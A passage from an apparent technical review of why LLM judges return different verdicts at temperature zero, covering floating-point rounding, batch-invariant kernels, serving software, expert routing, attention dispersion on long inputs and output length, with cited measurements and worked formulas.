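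A server that received the same requests again, batched in the same way, would therefore return the same answers. The answers look random to each user because the other users' requests change.

### Number format, hardware and software

Yuan and colleagues measured how much whole answers can change with the set-up. They gave mathematics and programming problems to four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. Each model ran in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran all 12 configurations in bfloat16, in FP16 (a 16-bit format with three more significant binary digits than bfloat16) and in FP32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

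| Model | bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The variation disappears in FP32, which is strong evidence that rounding causes it. The 9.15-point figure needs more caution because the set has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the same model's accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of just 1.04 points. Yet more than 90% of its bfloat16 answers there differed somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The wording of answers therefore changes far more than the share that are correct. Accuracy also understates how many results changed, since an answer that becomes wrong cancels out one that becomes right.

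One pair of diverging answers in the paper fits the bfloat16 example closely. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. These probabilities imply a logit gap of 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second. This 0.125 change in the gap equals one bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32, and it was enough to change the word and everything after it.

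The two DeepSeek models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, also produced outputs that varied widely in length. For a typical AIME problem, the standard deviation of the token count across configurations was more than 9,000, compared with 211 and 119 for the other two models. Part of this difference comes from the token limits, which were 32,768 for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others. The variation still matters when users cannot turn off a judge's reasoning.

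Token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. Extra GPUs probably add variation because they split the work further and then combine their subtotals. These comparisons change the setup deliberately, so they show how far answers can move between configurations, but they don't measure how often a fixed service would change a verdict.

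A provider can also change greedy answers by updating its serving software, even if the model and its version name stay the same. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the component of the serving program that computes attention, which altered the text of the answers to between 39% and 55% of prompts. Verma also cites a comparison of five serving programs in which one model's score on a mathematics test differed by up to 16.6 points, though some of that gap came from different default settings rather than rounding.

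### Reruns, batches and near ties

If core timing caused the variation, repeating a run on one machine should change some answers with nothing else changed. Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, in bfloat16 on a single GPU. As a reference, they ran each prompt alone, with one new token per pass through the model and at most 128 tokens per answer. When they repeated this run for 60 prompts, all 60 answers were identical. About eight other jobs were using the same GPU, so the timing of its cores must have varied. This adds to the evidence against the timing explanation, although with 60 prompts the true rate of change could still be as high as 6%.

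Running the prompts in batches of four changed 104 of 150 answers (69.3%). Some of this may be due to padding, the filler tokens that bring prompts of different lengths to the same length. Padding alone changed 68.0% of answers. Speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and checks them in a single pass, changed 60.0%. All three are ordinary ways of running a model efficiently, and none would alter a greedy answer in exact arithmetic. They change the dimensions of the matrices that the GPU multiplies, which changes the order of the additions.

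The three techniques produced 296 answers that departed from the reference, all of them first at a token where the reference margin was 0.375 or less, which is at most three bfloat16 steps. In 39% of these cases the top two logits were exactly tied. Across all tokens, the median margin was 3.12, and only 10.9% of margins were 0.375 or less. The largest disturbances were well above 0.375, but they did not change the chosen token where the top logit was far enough ahead.

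Near ties also explain why answers changed more often on some tasks than on others. With speculative decoding, 41% of answers to arithmetic problems changed, compared with 74% and 81% on two sets of science questions. Margins of 0.25 or less were about twice as common in the science answers. A rubric that produces more near ties could likewise make a judge's scores less consistent, even on the same server.

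Most of the changes did not affect the conclusion. Khan and Kumar R compared the first option letter named in each answer to the multiple-choice science questions. Among 192 altered answers where both versions named a letter, only two named different ones. The equivalent for a judge would be an explanation that changes while the verdict stays the same. But some of these letters may have come before the text diverged, in which case they could not have changed. Different explanations can also lead to the one correct option in a multiple-choice question, whereas a borderline essay may have no single correct score, and the near tie may be between two scores.

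The model was far smaller than any commercial judge. The rates were similar for a version with 1.7 billion parameters, where speculative decoding changed 69% of 45 answers and padding changed 73%. However, larger models may well have different margins.

Running a prompt alone made the model's output repeatable but no more accurate. Khan and Kumar R compared the model's token choices with those of an FP32 copy at 5,380 positions. The reference run, which processed the prompt alone, differed from the FP32 copy at 34 positions, and speculative decoding differed at 24. So when a judge's score varies between 7 and 8, there is no reason to treat the score from an otherwise idle server as the true one.

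### Hypotheses about closed services

Thinking Machines Lab argues that changing server load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give different answers at temperature zero. For closed models this is an inference from open ones, because outsiders can't replace a provider's kernels and repeat the experiment. The inference is plausible because providers have the same incentive to batch requests. The other two causes Ayyagari lists, mixture-of-experts routing and mixed hardware, could add to the variation.

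In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to the few sub-networks, or experts, that it scores highest for that token. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one receives the token, and that may shift the logits much more than rounding alone. Some designs also limit how many tokens from one batch can go to each expert, so other users' tokens could displace a token from its preferred expert and change the result even in exact arithmetic.

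Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman experiment, is a mixture-of-experts model. Batch-invariant kernels made all of its answers identical, so expert routing added no variation on that server. Routing could still add variation on a closed service that limits the number of tokens per expert.

Zhu and colleagues note that data centres combine several generations of GPUs and that leading providers increasingly use chips from several manufacturers, so the same request could run on different chips at different times. They gave five open models 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems on two NVIDIA GPUs and one from AMD. In bfloat16, between 8.0% and 16.5% of answers differed from an FP32 reference, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.01% in FP32. These rates compare answers with the reference, so they don't give the chance that two GPUs will disagree with each other. But the FP32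 result shows that differences between chips have almost no effect on answers once the rounding is fine enough.

Users of a closed judge cannot test these causes separately, because they cannot hold the batch, the routing or the chip constant. Comparing flip rates at busy and quiet times would help little, since a change in load may alter all three at once. The provider could separate the causes by logging all three for a set of repeated requests.

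### Removing the noise at its source

A provider could remove the cause of the inconsistency by making the server always return the same answer to the same input, though the server would run somewhat slower. Averaging a judge's repeated runs only reduces the effect on its scores.

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In attention, for example, the model sums over all earlier tokens. Thinking Machines Lab describes a case with 1,000 of them. An ordinary kernel splits them according to how many cores it needs to occupy, perhaps into four parts of 250. The batch-invariant kernel splits them after every 256 tokens, however many cores are free, which gives three parts of 256 and one of 232.

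The server must also cut long inputs at fixed points during prefill. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the example of two 6,000-token inputs on a server that reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time. Normally the server fills the space left after the first input with as much of the second as fits, so the cut depends on the first input's length. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the server cuts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens. In tests with 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, and the deterministic mode always produced one.

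Fixed splits use the GPU less efficiently. In a speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard kernels, 55 seconds with its first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after it improved the attention kernel. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34%, with most results between 25% and 45%. With 8,192 tokens each of input and output, the slowdown ranged from 24% to 45%, depending on the attention software. At its release in September 2025, the LMSYS mode did not support mixture-of-experts models or splitting a model across more than two GPUs. Gond and colleagues cite a later contribution to vLLM, another open-source serving program, that brings batch invariance to the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 on eight GPUs.

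The slowdown also affects users who don't need repeatable answers, because all requests in a batch run through the same kernels. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch slowed to 415 tokens per second. This gives providers a commercial reason not to turn on deterministic mode for everyone.

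Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, confines most of the extra work to the requests that need it. The server generates tokens as usual with fast kernels, then recomputes a fixed number of them, such as 64, together in one pass. Because this pass always has the same dimensions, it always adds numbers in the same order. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one, discards the rest and continues from there. Checking many tokens at once is much faster than generating them one by one, and mismatches are rare.

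LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second when one of 11 requests required a deterministic answer, which was within 3% of normal speed. In the least favourable test, the server had to recompute 11% of the tokens. All 4,096 requests in that test required deterministic answers, and the inputs were scientific papers averaging about 7,000 tokens. The speed tests covered only one model, with 8 billion parameters. The prototype also cannot reuse a stored key-value cache between requests, which would be a drawback for a judge that answers many questions about the same long document.

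When Khan and Kumar R recomputed only the tokens with small margins in speculative decoding, 58 of 100 answers still differed from the reference, compared with 61 without the correction. The recomputed tokens relied on a key-value cache that earlier passes had filled with slightly different numbers. When the researchers also rebuilt that part of the cache, all 100 answers matched, but the model needed about seven passes per token instead of one. LLM-42 avoids the problem by overwriting the cache with the results of each check.

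The remaining option is higher precision, which also works across different types of GPU. Batch-invariant kernels don't, because each type has its own instructions and divides sums differently. But FP32 is slow on modern GPUs, which are built for 16-bit arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues found that it took 4.2 to 13.1 times as long per token. Their own method, HEAL, represents a number as a 16-bit value plus a 16-bit correction. It reduced the share of answers that differed from the FP32 reference to 0.1% or less, but added 70% to 120% to the time per token.

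Providers could offer repeatable answers even on models that no longer accept a temperature of zero. SGLang's deterministic mode lets a user attach a seed, a number that determines all the random draws for a request. According to LMSYS, the same input and seed then always give the same answer, even at a temperature above zero.

Even a repeatable verdict on a close call would depend on how the provider arranged the arithmetic. Khan and Kumar R ran their model with a fixed number of token positions in every pass, both with and without speculative decoding. The two sets of answers agreed on all 100 prompts, but 66 differed from the model's answers when it processed one token per pass. A judge on such a server would return the same score every day until the provider changed its kernels or hardware, when some of its closest verdicts could change.

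## The theory that long inputs make attention uncertain

The conjecture is that a longer input spreads the model's attention over more tokens, so the passages that should decide the score receive less weight. The evidence for any one score would then be weaker and the margin between neighbouring scores narrower, so a small disturbance could change the score. A theorem supports the claim that attention spreads out, but the effect on the score depends on what else the input contains.

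### Where the conjecture comes from

In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) had LLM judges rate 150 novels from a collection that averages 121,000 tokens per book. The closed models' scores varied between runs even at temperature zero. Yang and Jin think the long context is the likely cause, because it makes a model more likely to focus on "uncertain or less relevant story elements".

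Yang and Jin suggest this explanation but don't test it. Their paper gives no figures for the variation between runs, and none of its experiments varies input length alone. Elsewhere, they attribute the variation to closed models not using pure greedy decoding, which would have nothing to do with length.

Most of the requests did not contain a whole book either. In one method, the judge scored each chapter separately, with a summary of the earlier plot, and Yang and Jin averaged the chapter scores. In another, it updated a running evaluation chapter by chapter. A third method gave it only excerpts and a summary of the plot and characters. The judge read whole books in one request only in a side test on books that fit within 128,000 tokens. In that test, GPT-4o's overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.055 with readers' ratings, compared with 0.152 when it scored the full test set by chapter.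 This suggests that judges are less accurate when they read a whole book at once, but the test didn't measure whether their scores are less repeatable.

Yang and Jin also point out that short-story judges have been more consistent, citing *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024). In that study, models rated 1,056 stories, averaging 375 tokens, three times each and were "remarkably self-consistent". The temperatures were 0.7 and 1, which should have made them less consistent, so the contrast with the novels is striking. But the two studies used different models and gave them different tasks. Chhun and colleagues asked for one rating on one criterion at a time, while Yang and Jin's judges wrote critiques of several aspects before giving an overall score.

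The more a judge writes, the more chances its output has to diverge between runs. When Khan and Kumar R tested speculative decoding, 32% of answers diverged from the reference within 64 tokens and 60% within 128. Long critiques could therefore make the novels' scores less stable, even if the model handled the long input well.

### How attention divides its weight

Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, which work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update the current token, the head multiplies that token's query with the key of every token read so far. Each product is an attention logit, which is high when the key matches the query. Softmax turns the attention logits into weights that add up to one:

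αᵢ = exp(eᵢ / θ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ / θ)

Here eᵢ is the attention logit of token i and αᵢ is its weight. The head's output is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by αᵢ. The formula is the same as the one for output probabilities, but θ is part of the model's design and is usually 1. The temperature a user sets applies only to the choice of the next token, so setting it to zero doesn't sharpen the model's attention.

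Suppose one token carries the evidence a judge needs, and its attention logit exceeds all the others by 8. If the others are equal and there are n tokens in total, the evidence token's weight is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + n − 1)

Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the token gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 2.9% among 100,000. Its share falls because softmax gives each irrelevant token a little weight and there are more of them, even though none has become a better match.

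For the token to keep a share p of the weight, its advantage must be ln(n − 1) + ln(p / (1 − p)). Only the first term depends on length, so the required advantage grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, rising by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length.

| Tokens | Weight with an advantage of 8 | Advantage needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 10.3 |
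| 100,000 | 2.9% | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 14.9 |

### The dispersion theorem

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proved that attention in a standard softmax model must disperse if the input grows long enough. If δ is the gap between a head's highest and lowest attention logits, no token's weight can exceed e^(δ/θ) / n, where n is the number of tokens and θ is the temperature of the attention softmax. If δ stays below some fixed limit, this bound falls towards zero as n grows, even for the most relevant token.

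The proof that δ has a limit starts from the model's finite vocabulary, which means the model begins with a finite set of possible vectors. Each layer either applies a continuous function to the vectors or takes weighted averages of them. Both operations keep the vectors within a bounded region whose size does not depend on the number of tokens. The queries and keys are therefore bounded, and so are their products, the attention logits.

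The input length at which this matters depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in two small open models on about 4,000 tokens of program code. It averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B, where individual heads ranged from 2.3 to 14.8, and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, where they ranged from 0.1 to 32.7. At 4,000 tokens, a head with a δ of 5.7 can give a single token at most 7% of its attention weight. A head with a δ of 14.8 could still give one token up to 96% at 100,000 tokens, if δ stayed the same. So some of a judge's heads may disperse at much shorter input lengths than others.

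The same researchers also trained a tiny model, with one attention head, to find the largest number in a set and return its label, one of ten. The training sets had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 81.3% on sets of 256 and 53.8% on sets of 1,024. On sets of 16,384 it was 12.4%, hardly better than guessing.

Dispersion probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The numbers all came from the same range, so the largest and second-largest were closer together in bigger sets, which made the task harder. The biggest sets were also about a thousand times larger than any the model was trained on. A commercial judge that accepts 100,000 tokens was presumably trained on much longer inputs than this model was.

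### From thin attention to a changed verdict

Dispersion alone cannot make two identical runs differ, because the same input and the same arithmetic produce the same attention weights every time, however small. Rounding and the other causes that Ayyagari proposes for unstable verdicts could all disturb the logits without dispersion. Dispersion could still amplify their effect by narrowing the margin between verdicts, so that the same disturbance flips more of them.

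Whether the margin narrows depends on the rest of the input. Suppose one attention head decides between a 7 and an 8, and the margin is a weighted average of the tokens' contributions. The evidence token alone would put "7" ahead by 4, and its attention logit again exceeds the others by 8. The table shows how far "7" leads for three kinds of surrounding text. In the last column, one in every 1,000 tokens carries the same evidence, and the rest of the text is neutral.

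| Tokens | Other text is neutral | Other text favours "8" by 1 | Evidence recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 3.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 3.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.12 | −0.86 | 3.00 |

The conjecture holds for neutral text. At 100,000 tokens, the lead is 0.12, slightly less than one bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32, so rounding could change the score.

If the other text pushes the judge towards "8", the score can easily change between runs only at intermediate lengths. At 10,000 tokens the two scores are nearly tied, but by 100,000 tokens "8" leads by 0.86, and the judge will return it on almost every run. If the correct score is 7, dispersion has biased the judge.

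When the evidence recurs throughout the input, length doesn't change the margin. Each relevant token gets less weight as the input grows, but there are more of them, and together they keep 75% of the weight. The conjecture is therefore more plausible for a judge that has to find one decisive detail, such as a figure that contradicts a company's annual report and may appear only once, than for one that rates style or tone, which a novel shows on every page.

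Veličković and colleagues also use a single decisive item to prove that dispersion causes errors. They compare a set that contains one large number and many copies of a smaller one with a set that contains only the smaller number. Once the large number's weight is too small for the number format to represent, the model returns the same answer for both sets. That answer is wrong for at least one of them, and the error repeats on every run.

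A real judge has many layers and heads, so an evidence token with 3% of one head's weight may have far more than 3% of the influence on the score. Residual connections carry each token's vector forward alongside attention's output, which preserves information that a dispersed head would average away. Later layers can also amplify small differences. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge both effects but argue that neither can prevent errors once every head that attends to the decisive token has dispersed.

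Measuring the margin between the top two scores in an open model would test the conjecture more directly than counting flips in a closed one. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) uses a design that would suit this test, though it measures attention rather than verdicts. It keeps the last 8,000 tokens of each input the same and adds only earlier text, up to a total of 64,000 tokens. An experimenter could put the judge's rubric and the evidence in the fixed part and record the margin as the input grows.

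### Attention entropy and uncertainty about the score

The usual measure of how widely a head spreads its weight is attention entropy:

H = −Σ αᵢ ln αᵢ

Attention entropy is zero when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n tokens have equal weight. Since the maximum rises with n, entropy can increase simply because the input is longer. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides entropy by ln n and calls attention completely dispersed if this ratio approaches 1 as the input grows.

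With one evidence token and an advantage of 8, the ratio rises from 0.33 at 1,000 tokens to 0.98 at 100,000. If the evidence recurs every 1,000 tokens, the ratio still rises to 0.60, even though the evidence's share of the weight stays the same and the margin stays at 3. So attention entropy can rise without making the score less certain.

Some papers describe attention entropy as uncertainty. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026), for instance, treats the last token's attention entropy as a summary of the model's "contextual uncertainty". For a judge, the uncertainty that matters is whether the next token will be "7" or "8", which output entropy measures by applying the same formula to the probabilities of the candidate tokens. Attention entropy can be high while output entropy is low, because a head can spread its weight over a hundred passages that all support a 7 and leave the model almost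 certain of the score. The reverse can happen when a head puts all its weight on one ambiguous sentence and the two scores are nearly tied.

*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) measured attention entropy and output entropy while four small models answered questions about common misconceptions. Attention entropy rose in all four as their answers got longer, but output entropy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

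| Model | Output entropy, early in the answer | Output entropy, late in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.865 | 0.477 |
| DeepSeek | 0.528 | 0.002 |
| Gemma | 0.508 | 0.996 |
| Qwen | 0.245 | 0.500 |

This is good evidence that the two quantities are separate, but weaker evidence about judges, because the added text was the model's own answer rather than a longer document to evaluate.

More context can also make a model more certain. *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) measured three models' uncertainty about the next token in passages from books such as *Ulysses*. Uncertainty fell as the models received more of the preceding text, then levelled off after a few hundred words. Those contexts were far shorter than a long judging input, and the next word of a novel depends heavily on the words just before it.

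Ayyagari's judges were also less consistent when they lacked context. They scored the MT-Bench follow-up questions without the earlier exchange, and those scores were about twice as unstable as the scores for the first questions. Including the exchange would have lengthened the input but also clarified what the follow-up questions referred to.

### How models keep attention focused

Under the theorem, a trained head can stay sharp at any length a judge actually receives if its logits are spread widely enough. Xu, Li and colleagues found such heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B (*From Rigid to Dynamic*, 2026). The attention entropy of these "rigid" heads stayed below 0.00001, so nearly all their weight went to one position. In other heads the entropy fluctuated, and a head could be rigid on one input but not on another.

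*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) notes that low attention entropy does not establish that a head has found the relevant tokens, so a sharp head isn't necessarily useful to a judge. In the same study, with inputs of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, the 10,000 positions with the highest weights held most of the total attention on average. At the longer length that is about 15% of the positions, so attention was far from uniform but still spread well beyond a single passage.

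Model designers can counteract dispersion by rescaling the attention logits. Vasylenko and colleagues describe a method called Scalable-Softmax, which multiplies the logits by a learned constant times ln n. If this gives the evidence token an advantage of c ln n, its weight becomes

nᶜ / (nᶜ + n − 1)

With c = 1.2, the weight rises with length, from 80% among 1,000 tokens to 91% among 100,000. If c is below 1, the weight still falls towards zero as length grows. When Vasylenko and colleagues let each head of a small model learn its own scaling, the heads learned very different patterns, and a simple logarithm fitted many of them poorly. This variation makes sense if some heads find a single detail while others average over the whole text.

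Veličković and colleagues instead adjust θ according to the entropy of the head's weights. In their test with the largest number, this raised accuracy on sets of 1,024 only from 53.8% to 57.7%. They describe it as an ad hoc fix to which the theorem still applies. Setting θ to zero would put all the weight on the top token, but a trained head sometimes gives its highest logit to the wrong token, and the model would then ignore the right one.

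Sparse attention gives some tokens a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko and colleagues replace softmax with a function called α-entmax, which subtracts a threshold from the scaled logits and sets any negative result to zero. With α = 2, a token whose logit exceeds all others by at least 1 gets all the weight, no matter how much irrelevant text is added. Their full method, which also rescales the logits, reached 95.3% accuracy on a synthetic recall task with 65,000 tokens after training on inputs of 64 tokens.

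*DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chunks of text. Its model uses α-entmax to choose the chunks relevant to the current token, then applies softmax to the tokens in those chunks. It matched the accuracy of full attention while skipping 75% of the input. Users of a closed judge generally can't tell whether it uses a method like this, so they can't assume that the softmax theorem applies to it.

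Some sparse methods might even make verdicts less repeatable. Several select a fixed number of chunks with the highest relevance scores. If two chunks are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding difference could swap one for the other and change the text the head attends to, much as it can change the choice of expert in a mixture-of-experts model. This is less of a risk with α-entmax, because a chunk's weight shrinks gradually to zero before it drops out.

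## Measurements of whether longer inputs give less repeatable answers

Attention dispersion could narrow the margin between two scores, but experiments are needed to show whether it does. A direct test would give a judge the same items at several input lengths and count how often its verdicts change. Several experiments come close to this, but some used very long inputs without a short-input comparison, and others compared inputs of different lengths that also belonged to different tasks. They give only weak support to the idea that input length by itself makes a verdict unstable. They better support a simpler explanation, that judges of long texts often write long rationales, which have more chances to diverge between runs.

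### Rounding error in long inputs

An attention head adds up contributions from every token it has read, so a longer input means a longer sum. Khan and Kumar R cite a 2024 microbenchmark of Flash Attention, kernels that compute attention block by block to save memory traffic. In bfloat16, Flash Attention's numerical deviation was about ten times that of ordinary attention and grew with sequence length. This is the most direct evidence that long inputs are noisier, but it covers only the output of a single attention computation. A larger deviation changes a verdict only if it still exceeds the margin when it reaches the logits.

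In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) estimate that the error in the attention sums during prefill grows with the square root of the number of tokens, if rounding errors are as likely to be positive as negative and so partly cancel. An input of 100,000 tokens would then have ten times the error of one with 1,000. Du and colleagues did not measure this growth, and the error may grow more slowly in real kernels. The final rounding to 16 bits, where Zhu and colleagues found most of the error, does not depend on how many tokens the sum covers.

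The server's scheduling could also affect long inputs more than short ones. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) lists chunked prefill and prefix caching among the optimisations that might make hosted models inconsistent. Chunked prefill cuts long inputs into pieces, and where it cuts can depend on other users' requests. At 8,192 tokens per piece, a 100,000-token report needs at least 12 cuts, while a 500-token input often needs none. With prefix caching, the server reuses the key-value cache from an earlier request that began with the same text, so it may compute a document's cache on one run and fetch it from storage on the next.

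Atil and colleagues could only speculate about these causes because they didn't control the hosted services. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the optimisations, its answers were identical every time. That result fits the batching experiments on open models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of chunking or caching, or show that either matters more for long inputs.

### Single-letter answers about novels

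*Factorized Context Attention* (Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues, 2026) tested how much batching changes Qwen3-4B's answers to four-option questions about whole novels with a median length of 150,000 tokens. The model answered with a single letter, so two runs could not diverge while generating a rationale.

The researchers processed the same 225 questions in batches of eight and then one sequence at a time. Changing the batch size shifted the scores of the answer options by a median of 0.25. One shift in ten was larger than 0.63, and the largest was 1.75. When they repeated a batched run on 11 questions, every score matched exactly, so the batch size alone accounts for the shifts.

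Each option's score is calculated from the difference between its logit and the logit for a fifth option, "Unsure". For logits of this size, the median shift is two bfloat16 steps and the largest is 14. When Khan and Kumar R tested speculative decoding on short arithmetic questions, rounding narrowed the gap between the top token and a rival by more than 0.375 at only about 1% of positions. The shifts on novels look larger, which is consistent with a length effect.

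The two experiments differ in too many other ways to support that conclusion. Khan and Kumar R used a smaller model and a different change to the arithmetic. Eltahir and colleagues' model never attended to a whole novel at once. Their method cuts the book into blocks of 500 tokens and arranges them in a square grid. The model answers the question once for each row, which covers a continuous stretch of the book, and once for each column, which samples blocks at regular intervals. For a novel of 150,000 tokens, each row or column contains at most about 9,000 tokens.

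The final score for an option is the sum of its best result from the rows and its best result from the columns. Rounding in several logits therefore affects each score, and a small shift can also change which row or column gives the best result. This could make the shifts larger even if the length of the novel had no effect. Running the same check on short texts would have shown how much of the shifts comes from the scoring method, but the researchers did not do this.

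Despite these shifts, the final answer differed on only five or six of the 225 questions, depending on how the researchers derived it. Six is 2.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 6%. Ayyagari found pairwise flip rates of about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on short texts, so the rate for novels is not obviously high. But the questions about novels have one correct option, and a judge choosing between a 7 and an 8 may face near ties more often.

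### First tokens and complete answers

If long inputs made the model uncertain from the start, its first token should already be unstable. Liang and Mi (2026) measured agreement on first tokens and on complete answers over the same long inputs in *KVSeal*. Their system compresses the key-value cache to save memory. It recovers every stored number exactly, but it splits the attention sums into different parts than the standard software does, and so rounds them differently.

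They compared the two systems on 200 examples from each of six long-text tasks, which included question answering and summarisation.

| Model | Same first token | Same complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | over 98% | 70.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | over 98% | 81.1% |

About nine in ten of the answers that differed therefore began with the same token and diverged later. This suggests that what a judge writes before its score affects repeatability more than reading a long text does. On inputs like these, a judge that gives its score first may be much more repeatable than one that first writes a page of reasoning.

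The figure for first tokens may be too favourable, though. When KVSeal has many new tokens to process at once, it can restore the uncompressed cache and use the standard attention kernel. The two systems may therefore have processed much of the input with the same arithmetic and started to differ mainly when generating the answer. The first word of a summary may also be far more probable than any alternative, as "The" often is. If a judge's first token is its score, however, the top two candidates could be nearly tied.

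Du and colleagues also found stable first tokens, but on short inputs. They ran the same models in bfloat16 and FP16 and compared the greedy answers. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, all 100 first tokens on a set of maths problems matched. The average margin at the first token was 0.70, while changing the format typically moved a logit by about 0.026. Yet 59 of the 100 complete answers differed. The pattern Liang and Mi found, in which first tokens are stable but answers diverge, can therefore also occur on short inputs.

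### Output length as a rival explanation

A judge can look much less repeatable on long texts just because its outputs are longer, even if it processes long texts as reliably as short ones. People often want a verdict on a novel to include a critique of its plot, characters and style, while a verdict on a short answer may be one letter. If two runs that had matched so far had a 0.5% chance of differing at each token, a 50-token output would be the same in both runs 78% of the time and a 500-token output only 8% of the time.

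In 2024, Atil and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. For each task they recorded the share of questions on which all ten runs chose the same option, and on which all ten wrote exactly the same text. Both shares tended to be lower where answers were longer, and all five models were more stable when they wrote less.

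GPT-3.5 was more stable on longer inputs when the prompt included worked examples, and the effect was weaker without them. This may not hold for long documents, because the inputs were exam-style questions with at most five examples.

The correlation with output length also has a weakness, because it compares different tasks. GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 99.6% of navigation puzzles but only 50% of college maths questions. A hard maths question may require more written working and also lower the model's confidence in its answer, so difficulty could partly explain the correlation. In the runs with worked examples, Atil and colleagues also found that models were more stable on tasks where they were more accurate.

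Experiments that follow answers token by token avoid this problem. In Khan and Kumar R's speculative-decoding test, the share of answers that had diverged rose from 32% at 64 tokens to 60% at 128. A constant risk of divergence per token would have given 54% at 128 tokens, so the risk did not fall over that range. They conclude that the divergence rate depends on how much the model writes and that no single rate describes a method.

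The risk seems to fall in longer answers. Du and colleagues tested this on 100 school-level maths problems and 50 harder competition problems. Answers to the school-level problems averaged about 170 tokens.

| Model | Average length on harder problems | Same answer, easier problems | Same answer, harder problems | Expected at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 606 tokens | 41% | 44% | 4% |
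| Llama 3.2 3B | 438 tokens | 31% | 30% | 5% |

The last column shows the share of longer answers that would have matched if the risk per token had stayed the same as in the shorter ones. The measured shares are far higher. They are imprecise because there were 50 problems, but even the lower ends of their 95% confidence intervals, 31% and 19%, are well above the predicted 4% and 5%.

A likely reason is that some prompts are much more prone to divergence than others and diverge early. For most of the models in the study, half of the first differences came within 34 to 50 tokens. Answers that still match after that are probably those in which the model has wide margins throughout. Going from a one-letter verdict to a 200-token rationale could therefore make answers much less repeatable, while going from 200 tokens to 600 might make little further difference. However, the comparison is between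 two number formats, and Du and colleagues found that repeated runs within one format always matched. On a hosted service the batch changes constantly, so the curve may level off at a different length.

Repeatability depends on the style of the answer as well as its length. Du and colleagues found that reasoning models gave identical answers in the two formats 10 to 15 percentage points less often than instruction-tuned models of the same size. They attribute this to more frequent near ties in the reasoning. A judge whose reasoning users cannot switch off may therefore be less repeatable on short texts as well as long ones.

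### Changed wording and changed verdicts

A different rationale does not always lead to a different verdict. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write programs in both number formats. Only 26.2% of the programs were identical across the formats, but 97.6% had the same test results. Most of the differences were in code that did the same job in another way.

The same model was less consistent on maths problems. Of 100 answers, 19 were correct in one number format and wrong in the other. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy was 27% in bfloat16 and 28% in FP16. For Llama 3.2 3B, which solved about two-thirds of the problems when prompted in its usual chat format, only 2% of answers changed between right and wrong. This may be because a model that often solves such problems can still reach the correct answer when its working changes, whereas a struggling model can reach many different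 answers.

Liang and Mi's two systems scored within one point of each other on every task, although 19% to 30% of the texts differed. The results are harder to interpret because the paper does not report how many individual answers became better or worse.

A judge's verdict on a borderline text may be as changeable as a model's answer to a maths problem that is hard for it, and numeric scores may be especially likely to change. Du and colleagues found that digits were eight times over-represented among the tokens that flipped between formats, though those tokens came from the working in maths problems and not from ratings.

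### Long agent runs

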